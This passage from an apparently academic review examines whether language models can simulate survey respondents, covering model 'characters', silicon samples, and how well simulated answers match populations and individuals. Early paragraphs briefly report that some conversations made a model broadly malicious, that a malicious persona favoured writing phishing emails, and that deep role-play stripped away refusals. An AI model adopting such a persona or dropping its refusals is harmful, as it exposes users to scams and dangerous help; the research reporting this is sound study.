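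The networks' internal activity also provides evidence of such a character. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers had three open-weight models answer questions in 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. Beckmann and Butlin report that the main dimension along which this activity varied ran from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. When a user kept asking one model to focus on its own experience, the model's activity moved away from the assistant end and it began to say it was conscious. It stopped saying this when the researchers kept its activity near the assistant end.

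A profile that recurs in fresh sessions would most naturally belong to the trained network, because nothing else carries over between them. But the same parameters can produce characters with incompatible aims. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which carefully written conversations about risky financial advice, or facts about Hitler, made a model broadly malicious without any further training. No single set of beliefs and desires would describe everything such a network does. The word ratings don't settle whether the network has its own profile, because Kriegmair and Wulff tested instruction-tuned models with one kind of prompt. The fingerprints they found could belong to the networks in general or only to the way the networks answer as assistants.

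The Assistant character has more consistent values than the network as a whole, and users meet it in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin consider the objection that a character is more like a personality than an individual, since many individuals can share a personality and one individual can change it. For example, the railway worker Phineas Gage is usually regarded as the same person after an iron rod passed through his brain and changed his character. They reply that a continuous body matters less for a language model than for a person, so a consistent set of values is a reasonable way to pick out an individual.

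Models can share a character, which is a more practical problem for a bias profile. If GPT-4o and DeepSeek both present a friendly, careful assistant, that character can't explain a difference in their framing effects. How far a model's choices follow its character is also uncertain. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study that found a direction in a network's internal activity tracking how much the current character liked a task. The direction was strongly active for creative writing when the model was its usual assistant, and for writing a phishing email when the model had a malicious character. This suggests at least some preferences change with the character. A role played on request may be shallower, though. An assistant told to play Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the role does not. Persona prompts may therefore be a weak test of whether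 decision biases follow the character.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities tied to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than to abstract models or pieces of hardware. This view fits the way a model's earlier answers shape its later ones. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that little except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion.

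Beckmann and Butlin answer that the network also stores internal states as it processes each word and draws on them later. When asked to follow a line ending in "grab it" with a rhyme, Claude had "rabbit" active internally before it began the next line. In their own experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as a conscious being, and edited only the stored states from its earlier replies. When asked who it was, the model called itself a ghost in the machine all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it. The experiment involved one model and one conversation, but it suggests that the stored states help maintain a character.

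Even if a conversation is an individual in this sense, framing experiments probably don't measure the profile of a single conversation. A tendency that appears across hundreds of fresh sessions can't belong to just one of them. Many of these sessions also end after the model answers with a single letter, which leaves no time for a separate profile to develop.

Beckmann and Butlin propose another candidate that combines the network and the character. It consists of the mechanisms in one network that shape its behaviour whenever a particular character is active, in any conversation. This candidate matches most of the experiments, which measured how one network answers in its default character.

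Researchers could separate the candidates by measuring framing effects on the same problems while changing only the network or only the character. If the pattern stayed the same when a network took on a deeply different character, it would belong to the network. If different networks showed the same pattern whenever they had the same character, it would belong to the character. If the pattern depended on both the network and the character, that would support the combined view.

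## Silicon samples: how well models reproduce a population's answers

One network can answer as many different characters, so researchers have tried to get a whole population's answers out of a single model by having it play each member in turn. They make such a silicon sample in four steps:

1. Take a real survey and note each respondent's characteristics, such as age, sex, education, income and party.
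2. Turn each respondent's characteristics into a persona prompt.
3. Open a fresh session for each persona, ask the survey question and record the answer.
4. Compare the simulated answers with the real ones.

A silicon sample of 1,000 therefore consists of 1,000 runs of one model, each starting from its own description. In most of the framing experiments, every run under a given wording started from the same description or from none. The expected share of simulated respondents who say yes is a weighted average:

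share = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Here *w* is the proportion of the real sample that fits a description, and *p* is the chance that the model answers yes when given that description. The researcher copies the *w*'s from the survey, so only the *p*'s come from the model.

### One person or a representative sample

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) made the case for the method in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person backstories from the records of real American survey respondents and had GPT-3, a base model, continue each one, for example by completing a sentence about how the person had voted. They argued that a model trained on many people's writing learns many distributions of opinion rather than a single political slant, and that the backstory selects one of them. They used the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social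 circumstances in a model match those in various human groups. They concluded that GPT-3 had a good deal of this fidelity for American politics.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) proposed a test called a Turing Experiment. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine has to pass for only one person, and it can imitate someone easy. An early program did oddly well by posing as a troublesome 13-year-old. In a Turing Experiment, the model has to simulate a representative sample of a study's participants, including the differences between them.

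Aher and colleagues varied only the surname and title of each simulated participant. One prompt was a written record of Ms. Olson being asked to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and it ended just before her answer. Where the possible answers were fixed, they used the model's probability for each one, which equals the share that answer would get over an unlimited number of runs. While adjusting the prompts so that the model nearly always gave a valid answer, they did not check whether the results matched the human ones.

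The largest model reproduced three well-known findings, from the ultimatum game (in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse), studies of sentences that seem ungrammatical at first reading, and Milgram's experiments on obedience. The fourth experiment, on the wisdom of crowds, unexpectedly failed with several recent models, including GPT-4. Most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions, such as the melting point of aluminium (660°C). Aher and colleagues, who called this the hyper-accuracy distortion, did not find it in older models and suspected that training models to be truthful had caused it. GPT-4 also wrote them a story in which a five-year-old correctly calculates that driving to the moon at 60 miles an hour would take 3,982 hours.

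If simulated people all know the melting point of aluminium, their average answer will be very accurate but their answers will barely vary. A silicon sample can therefore get the average right but not the spread, and the evidence on the two is quite different.

### How close the averages come

In 2023 a team of political scientists built a silicon sample from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US citizens. They gave ChatGPT (running on GPT-3.5) the characteristics of 7,530 people who took part in 2016 or 2020, including their income, party, ideology and interest in politics. The model answered as each person, rating 16 groups, such as Republicans, Muslims and immigrants, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers repeated this 30 times per person and collected 3.6 million ratings.

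The overall simulated averages put the groups in largely the right order, and each was within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a lenient standard, since a standard deviation on these questions was around 20 points. The errors were more obvious within each party. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme, especially Black Republicans. Many of these averages were off by 10 to 20 points.

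Errors of this kind can cancel out in the national figure, as when a model overstates support for a policy by 10 points among Democrats and understates it by 10 points among an equal number of Republicans. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, silicon samples came within four points of the population percentages on frequently asked political questions, but the errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the academic study found something similar.

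Familiar questions also make the method look more accurate than it is. In a later study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight tried to build the best simulated poll it could. The poll recovered the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of high-profile political questions but failed on almost everything else.

An election held after a model's training is a cleaner test, because the result can't be in the training data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with ordinary polling averages in 14 races. On a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, the error in the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points for the simulated polls and 6.4 for the polling averages. With only 14 races, some of that difference could be luck.

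The Pew Research Center reached a more negative conclusion in September 2026 after testing "digital twins", which are simulated respondents built from the profiles of particular people. In Pew's report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reported that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

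A model can misjudge how people answer in general, which is what polls measure, and still predict how much a change in an experiment's materials will shift their answers. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, describes a project by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated the participants of 70 survey experiments. Its estimates of 476 effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, but they tended to be too large. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged.

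Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) found the same exaggeration in *A large-scale replication of scenario-based experiments*. They had three models take part in 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, 73% to 81% of the main effects were significant and in the original direction, as were 46% to 63% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. But where the original experiment had found no effect, the models produced a significant one in 68% to 83% of cases. This makes the high replication rate less impressive, because a method that usually finds an effect will replicate most true ones.

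Some of the agreement may also depend on the exact published materials. Cummins cites work by Dillion and colleagues in which models' moral judgments correlated with people's at above 0.9. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* then made small wording changes that altered the meaning of moral scenarios. People's judgments changed accordingly, while the models' ratings stayed nearly the same. This is the reverse of a framing effect, in which rewording changes people's judgments without changing the meaning. A simulated participant should respond to both kinds of rewording as people do.

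### Too little spread within groups

The spread of a silicon sample matters to anyone using it to plan a real study, because it affects how many people they think they need. The political scientists who used ChatGPT gave the example of a researcher testing whether Americans have become more polarised since 2012, as measured by the gap between how warmly they rate their own party and the other one. In the human data, the gap had grown by 7.8 points, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In the simulated data, it had grown by 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.1. To have a 99% chance of detecting the change, the researcher would need about 300 people based on the human data, but only 33 based on the simulated data.

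The required sample size depends on the square of the standard deviation divided by the square of the change. The narrow spread alone therefore makes the estimated sample size nearly four times too small, and the exaggerated change shrinks it by another factor of two and a half. A narrow spread probably also helps explain why Cui and colleagues' models showed so many effects where people had shown none. When answers hardly vary, even a trivial difference between two conditions can be statistically significant.

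A model's answers can also have the right overall spread when the spread between and within groups is wrong. A sample's variance is the variance of the group averages plus the average variance within the groups, so an error in one can offset an error in the other. The table shows two imaginary samples, each half Democrats and half Republicans, rating the Democratic Party from 0 to 100.

| | Real sample | Simulated sample |
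|---|---|---|
| Average among Democrats | 70 | 83 |
| Average among Republicans | 40 | 27 |
| Overall average | 55 | 55 |
| Standard deviation within each party | 25 | 8 |
| Overall standard deviation | 29 | 29 |

The simulated sample is closer to two people copied many times than to a varied population, which a comparison of only the overall averages and standard deviations would miss. If the ratings within each party follow a bell curve, about a third of the real Republicans rate the Democratic Party above 50, compared with only about one in 500 of the simulated ones.

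Pew's test, reported in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), found errors in this direction. Simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. The ChatGPT study also found exaggerated party differences and standard deviations far smaller than the human ones.

Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, on topics from health to crime. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated or understated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about people's own experience, such as their access to services, the differences disappeared. The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial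 and ethnic minorities.

Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's average. A model can do worse than this average and still correctly predict which group agrees more. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement. Giving both groups the average of 50% is wrong by 5 points for each, while a model that estimates 62% and 38% gets the order right but is wrong by 7 points for each. If the model's overall average is correct and it gets the direction right, it is less accurate than the survey average when it more than doubles the true difference. It is also less accurate if it gets the direction wrong, and it can be if its answers for all the groups are too high or too low. The result does show that a persona prompt can make a survey estimate less accurate than using no information about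 the group.

Minority opinions within a group are the most likely to disappear. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the 2020 election study's questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration. The models' answers were far more uniform than people's and underrepresented minority views. Accuracy also depended on how finely the researchers grouped the answers, so a model could do well for women as a whole, for example, but badly for smaller groups of women. Li and colleagues suggest that the models favour the most common answer because it is the one most likely to be correct for any given person.

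This explanation shows that a model could give uniform answers even if it had learned how a population's views are split. Suppose 70% of the people who fit a description hold a view. A forecaster who wants to guess as many of their views correctly as possible should predict that view every time. The forecaster will be right 70% of the time but will never predict the minority view. A simulator that matched the population would give the majority view in 70% of runs, and would be right about individuals 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

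Models also reproduce the relations between answers poorly. When the political scientists used ChatGPT's ratings to estimate how characteristics such as age or income relate to people's feelings, 48% of the estimates differed significantly from those based on human ratings, and almost a third of those that differed had the opposite sign. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a national survey of American attitudes, on 52 questions.

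### Why assistant training narrows the answers

A base model scores best in training when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If 60% of the people in some type of text favour a policy and 40% oppose it, the ideal prediction is 60–40. Training a model as an assistant usually adds a stage that rewards the model for good answers. If one answer scores even slightly higher than the others, the model gets the most reward by always giving it. Developers normally limit how far this stage can change the model, so the probabilities become more lopsided without reaching 100%.

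As a simplified example, suppose that this training raises the odds between two answers to the fourth power, and that the base model's probabilities for those answers were slightly too close to even.

| Question | People | Base model | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people agree | 95–5 | 80–20 | 99.6–0.4 |
| People are divided | 60–40 | 58–42 | 78–22 |

Training reduces the error from 15 points to about 5 on the first question, where people agree, but increases it from 2 points to 18 on the second, where they differ.

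*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test how well models predict the distribution of a group's answers. The best model tested scored 40.8, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than spreading answers evenly over the options. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them on questions where people were divided. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason before it answered did not help.

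A test made up mostly of questions that people agree on would therefore favour assistants over base models, while a test of divisive questions would favour base models. In close replications of the disease problem, people were divided under both wordings, so assistant training is likely to exaggerate the majority under each.

Some evidence conflicts with the finding that models give narrow answers. When researchers gave models survey questions without personas and compared the results with US census data, the models' answers were spread more evenly over the options than those of any human population examined, even after instruction tuning. Results may differ partly because of how researchers ask the questions, since shuffling the options can make a fixed preference for one position look like varied opinion. An even spread of answers can therefore be as poor a sign that a model resembles a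 population as a narrow spread.

### Attempts to restore the spread

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature. In the example above, a temperature of 4 would exactly undo the training's effect, but it would also bring back the 15-point error on the question where most people agree. Matching people's answers would take a temperature of about 1.9 on that question and 3.2 on the other, so no single setting works for both. High temperatures also damage the text, and Cummins got nonsense from some models at a temperature of 2. A researcher who can read the model's probabilities, as Aher and colleagues did, can rescale them without generating text, but would still need to know how much to rescale them for each question.

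Another remedy is to ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, instead of simulating individuals. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a test by Prolific, a company that supplies human participants to researchers. Prolific surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products, then tried to reproduce their answers. Simulating individuals from demographic personas produced three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model for the totals. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, the figures for GPT-6.1 Sol imply that using personas increased the error by only about 12%. Both comparisons favoured asking directly, but the size of the increase in error seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

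Asking a model directly for a percentage may well be the better way to get a survey estimate, but it doesn't simulate a population. A model that answers "72%" when asked how many people take the sure option is forecasting a group's choices. A psychology textbook contains the same figure without simulating the people it describes.

Developers can also train a model on the distribution of human answers instead of on the single best answer. Cummins cites Cao and colleagues, who did this with international surveys and brought the model's answers closer to the real distributions. The small models that Huang, Li and Shao trained on survey answers also came close to the real shares. Verasight had more trouble when it trained models on its own respondents' answers. Where this approach works, it shows that a network can produce a realistic spread of answers after special training on survey data, but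 it doesn't show that an ordinary assistant already represented the population's range of answers.

### How much depends on the researcher's settings

Every silicon sample involves choices that a survey of people doesn't, and most have no obviously correct option. Cummins measured how much a few of these choices matter by simulating the same 85 real people in 252 different ways. He had their answers to two questionnaires, one measuring their belief that people generally get what they deserve and the other comparing their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

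Four of his nine models had a setting for how much they reasoned, and he ran these at low and high. He ran the other five at four temperatures, which makes 28 combinations of model and setting. He tested each combination with three levels of demographic information (none, only age and gender, or an extensive description) and three ways of presenting the questions (all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one by one), for a total of 252 configurations.

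Cummins compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. For the questionnaire on deserved outcomes, whose scores run from 6 to 36, the average distance between simulated and human answers was 19% of the scale, or nearly 6 points. Two samples drawn from the human data differed by about 3% of the scale, or 1 point. For gut feelings, the figures were 7% and 2%. A wrong average and a wrong spread both increase this distance, so a large distance could come from either or both.

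Some configurations did about as well as a second human sample. But doing well on one questionnaire hardly predicted doing well on the other (correlation 0.12, not statistically significant), so researchers have little reason to assume that settings that worked on one questionnaire will work on the next. The configurations were also poor at ranking the 85 people from low to high, which is a test of individual fidelity.

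The two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 among the people. Across the configurations, the simulated correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.71. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, given an extensive description and asked one question at a time. Changing only the temperature gave 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Chance explains some of the variation between configurations. Cummins simulated each person once per configuration, and a correlation calculated from 85 respondents can easily be off by 0.2. Chance could account for the difference between 0.24 and 0.00, but probably not for the difference between 0.24 and −0.18. If the settings made no difference and every configuration had a true correlation of 0.21 (the average Cummins found), chance should have produced estimates between roughly −0.1 and 0.5. The range was considerably wider, so the settings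 did matter, though less than the raw range suggests. Repeating each configuration would have separated the effect of the settings from chance.

The human correlation of 0.26 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. With so many estimates spread over a wide range, a few were bound to fall close to 0.26. A researcher who tries many configurations and reports the best match may have found that match by chance. Cummins recommends trying a range of defensible settings, reporting all the results, and registering the final choice in advance.

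Settings can also change without the researcher changing them. The political scientists who used ChatGPT in April 2023 repeated their prompts in July and got a different distribution of answers, because OpenAI had updated the model in between.

### A population that appears only under some prompts

As the formula at the start of the section shows, a silicon sample takes its population's proportions (so many young conservatives, so many retired teachers) from the survey. The model has at most a set of conditional answers, one for each description. Argyle and colleagues' idea that one model contains many distributions of opinion therefore does not mean that the model contains a population, although it is sometimes read that way.

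In Cummins's study, some configurations gave identical answers for all 85 people. Most of these used temperature 0 and no demographic information, so identical answers were expected, because the prompts were the same and the software was not drawing at random. Real people's answers would still vary if their demographic information were left out.

A researcher can test without human data whether the groups in a model's simulated public have consistent proportions. The researcher asks the model for each group's opinion and then for the opinion of the public as a whole. Suppose the model puts support for a policy at 70% among Democrats, 55% among independents and 40% among Republicans. If these groups cover everyone, overall support must lie between 40% and 70%, so no mixture of them could produce an answer of 75%. For the proportions to be consistent, the model's overall answers would have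 to fall within the possible range and also fit the same mixture of groups across many questions.

The population claim has a reasonable defence. Human survey answers also depend on the wording and order of the questions, even though they come from a real population. A model might likewise contain a population that only some prompts elicit. On this view, Cummins's results reflect bad measurement.

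The defence works better for changes to the questions than for changes to the description of the respondent. Political scientists have found that reordering the same facts about each respondent in a model's prompt can change the overall result of a simulated poll by ten points or more. In a human survey, the order in which someone lists a respondent's age and income can't affect that respondent's opinion. If the order changes the simulated answers, each ordering produces a somewhat different public, and only a comparison with real people can show which one is right. The prompt that seems to reproduce the population is then partly a product of the human data used to choose it.

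The defence of silicon samples would be much stronger if one prompting method, fixed in advance, reproduced both the average and the spread of people's answers to many new questions. So far, models have mostly succeeded in matching averages on familiar political topics. That fits a model that has learned a lot about what groups of people tend to think and can use it when a prompt names the group. It is weaker evidence that the model's answers vary as people's do.

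This is even weaker evidence about the framing experiments, because most of them used no personas. Even if persona prompts could reproduce the American public perfectly, a hundred runs of the disease problem without personas would be a hundred answers from whatever character the model adopts by default, not a sample of that public.

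## Whether simulated respondents match particular people

Suppose 60 of 100 real respondents say yes to a question, and 60 of the 100 personas based on them also say yes. Every persona might have given the same answer as the person it describes. Randomly reassigning the simulated answers among the personas would keep the 60–40 split, but only about 52 personas would then match their originals (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Comparing the distributions gives the same result in both cases, so we can't use it to determine whether the simulated answers are related to the people behind the personas.

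Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, use this point to separate three levels of fidelity:

- Item-mean fidelity: the average simulated answer to each question matches the average human answer, which they call the item mean.
- Distributional fidelity: the simulated answers also have the same spread and shape as the human ones.
- Individual fidelity: each simulated answer also departs from the item mean in the way that the particular person's answer does.

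Shuffling simulated answers between people leaves the average and distribution of answers to each question unchanged, but the answers no longer match the individuals they are assigned to. If a researcher swaps whole sets of answers, the correlations between questions also stay the same, so a model could pass the joint-answer test by simulating realistic people who don't exist.

Few studies check whether simulated respondents match particular people. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, including 52 that tested models as stand-ins for people and broadly supported the idea. Of these 52, 35 checked only averages, 11 checked distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported how accurate it would have been to predict the average answer to each question for every participant.

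### The parts of one answer

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the item mean, a stable difference from that mean, and noise. Suppose a respondent, Dana, rates her support for three kinds of public spending from 0 to 100, and does so again a month later.

| Spending on | Everyone's average | Dana's first answer | Dana's second answer | Stable departure | Person signal | Person-by-item signal |
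|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 70 | 80 | 90 | +15 | +5 | +10 |
| Parks | 60 | 60 | 40 | −10 | +5 | −15 |
| Museums | 40 | 45 | 55 | +10 | +5 | +5 |

Dana's two answers about trains average 85, a stable departure of +15 from everyone's average of 70. Her three stable departures average +5, so she rates public spending slightly higher than other people do. Ahn and colleagues call this general tendency the person signal. The rest of each stable departure is the person-by-item signal: Dana rates trains higher and parks lower than her general tendency would suggest. Whatever changes between the two occasions is noise. Her first answer about trains is therefore 70 + 5 + 10 − 5 = 80, where the −5 is noise. The noise in this example cancels exactly over two answers, but it wouldn't in real data, so Ahn and colleagues estimated the size of each part from many people and questions at once.

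Suppose a forecaster who knows nothing about Dana predicts everyone's average answer to each question (the item mean) and misses her six answers by about 12 points on average. A common accuracy score is 100 minus the average error, so the forecaster scores 88. Dana's second answers differ from her first by about 13 points, so her own repeat scores 87. By this measure, the item mean predicts Dana's first answers slightly better than her second answers do, although it contains nothing about her views on parks.

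### How much of a person the models recovered

Ahn and colleagues scored existing predictions, or predictions from an existing model, on four public datasets. Twin-2K-500 is a long survey, and the Megastudy contains answers to new questions from people who had already taken it. SocSci210 collects 210 social science experiments. The fourth is the American National Election Study, with the GPT-3 answers that Argyle and colleagues generated for their original silicon samples.

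To measure how well the predictions matched individual people, they subtracted the item mean from both the human answers and the predictions, then calculated how much variance the two sets of deviations shared.

| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance shared by departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
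| Election study | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the model in all four datasets. The comparison somewhat favors the item mean, because it comes from other people's answers to the same question, which the models didn't have. A model with slightly wrong averages could be less accurate than the item mean even if it distinguished people well. Still, the comparison shows that a score in the seventies requires no information about the person.

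The shared variance is more informative. Its range of 1.8% to 10.8% corresponds to correlations between about 0.14 and 0.33. In the Megastudy, correcting for GPT-4.1's errors in the averages raised its shared variance only from 4.4% to 5.7%. The predictions are still linked to particular people. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned them to other participants 10,000 times, the shared variance never exceeded 0.036%.

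Some of what the models missed is noise, which nobody could predict. Twin-2K-500 lets us estimate how much, because its participants answered 49 of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Stable departures made up 61.2% of the variance around the item means, with 54.8 percentage points from the person-by-item signal and 6.4 from the person signal. Some of the stability could come from people remembering their earlier answers, as the students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's study seem to have done, but memory probably matters less after four weeks than after the 50 minutes in that study.

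The model recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the person-by-item signal, while people's own earlier answers recovered 88% and 58%, respectively. So most of what the model missed was stable over time in each person.

Recovery also depended heavily on the topic. The model recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal on ten questions about support for policies, but less than 1% on the 29 questions outside that task, although people's departures were almost as stable there. Those 29 seem to include the survey's 21 questions from between-subjects experiments, which are closer to framing problems than policy opinions are.

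### Richer descriptions and further training

In the Megastudy, giving the model a fuller description of the person raised the shared variance from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the person's records from the earlier survey, including personality measures and economic preferences. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step didn't improve on this, and neither did switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

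Ahn and colleagues also used the records in a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that learns how each fact about a person relates to their answers. It reached 9.0% in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the models' figures. The regression had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even so, the records contained useful information that the models didn't use, so a lack of information about the person can't fully explain the models' poor results.

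Extra detail in a persona also has to come from the person it represents. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had language models invent jobs, beliefs and life stories for personas whose basic traits came from census data. The data recorded age, sex, race and state together. Census tables usually give separate totals for each trait, and combining those freely may produce implausible people, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance. The more detail the models added, the further the simulated election results were from the real ones. With the most detailed personas, Llama 3.1 70B had the Democrats winning every state in 2024.

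Another remedy is to fine-tune a model on human answers. One team had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers from the earlier survey, and Ahn and colleagues tested that model on the Megastudy. For a typical question, the spread of the simulated answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the person-by-item signal it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points of the variance. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning a smaller model reduced recovery from 5.7 points to 0.5. The averages became less accurate too.

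These results are compatible because a model can widen the spread of its answers by adding variation unrelated to the person being simulated, which makes individual predictions worse. A researcher who looked only at the spread would have concluded that fine-tuning had fixed GPT-4.1's simulated population, even though its members had become less like the people they represented.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model about particular studies without teaching it much about people. One version of the Qwen model in the table shared 7.6% of variance with human departures on the 170 studies in its training data, but 0.7% on 40 new studies.

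### Agents built from interviews

The best-known claim that a language model can simulate particular people comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The researchers then put each person's whole transcript into a prompt and had GPT-4o answer questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, these "agents" gave the person's own answer 69% of the time. When the people repeated the survey two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 81% of the time. The headline result of 85% is the first figure divided by the second.

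Dividing a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency is reasonable, because the simulation shouldn't be penalized for failing to predict a change of mind. But a prediction that ignores the person can also score well, so a score of 85% doesn't mean the agent has captured 85% of a person. In Twin-2K-500, predicting the mean answer to each item reached 92.6% of people's repeat accuracy, while the model reached 89.0%.

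Park and colleagues have since provided such a baseline. They revised the paper in 2026 under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, switched to Claude Opus 5.5, and dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches with the person's answers | Relative to the person's own repeat |
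|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 75% on the headline measure. Giving the model a person's demographics improved on this by almost nothing, and with GPT-4o it did worse (56.2% matches). Giving it the person's interview closed half of the gap between the most common answer and the person's own answers when asked again, and giving it both the interview and survey answers closed two thirds.

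A simulation can match a person's answers more often than the person's own repeat answers do. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. Two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a forecaster who always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. A simulation that scores 100% on this measure could therefore still miss something stable about the person.

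The best defence of the interview agents comes from another test in the revised paper, in which Park and colleagues compared each simulated person with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. Agents given only demographics agreed with the generic simulation 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person more often (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). A model that only predicted typical answers couldn't produce that reversal.

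These agents did much better than the models that Ahn and colleagues tested. The studies use different measures, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the subject matter probably contributed to the gap too. The General Social Survey asks about work, religion and political views, and the interviews covered much of the same ground. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one survey question in ten and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. This fits Ahn and colleagues' finding that recovery was much higher on policy opinions than elsewhere.

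The advantage disappeared when people made choices with money at stake. Park and colleagues used five economic games, with decisions such as how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents with interviews and survey answers were off by 0.29, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The researchers attribute the agents' error to choices that were too close to those that would earn the most money. An open-weight model that they fine-tuned on participants' own answers did slightly better (0.24), but mostly by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

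Three of the researchers later founded a company that sells simulations of people, but they had already collected the data. The revised paper also openly reports the weak results on the games, the part of the study closest to a test of decision biases.

### From one set of answers to another

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, used survey answers as a cheaper alternative to interviews. They gave three open-weight models a Taiwanese voter's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 election survey, along with five background facts, and asked for the same voter's answers to 14 other questions. The prompts also stated how common each answer was in the population, so comparing the models with the majority answer is fairer than it was in Ahn and colleagues' study.

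The best model, Qwen3.5, matched 52.1% of the answers. Giving everyone the majority answer matched 46.6%, and a random forest, a standard statistical method, matched 58.3% after training on about 960 other respondents. Qwen3.5 therefore made about half of the random forest's improvement over the majority answer. Ku and colleagues point out that Qwen3.5 achieved roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy, but this is a less useful summary because the majority answer achieved 80%.

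The models did best on questions tied to party loyalty. Their average accuracy was 67% on which party would best improve welfare, about the same as the random forest's. Their average accuracy was 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, measured from 0 to 10, compared with 56% for the random forest. One model's answers to that question were 24% more spread out than people's, but it matched only 28% of people's answers. Ku and colleagues had no repeated answers, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining error was noise.

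People may be less consistent from one experimental task to another than they are in their political opinions. Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur to predict people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments, but they didn't have data on the same people across experiments. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected such data for *Cross-Centaur*. Their public dataset contains 261,551 decisions by 591 people across 12 tasks, including gambles, learning from rewards, and sharing money. They trained a version of Centaur on these data to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another, and tested it on people who weren't in the training data.

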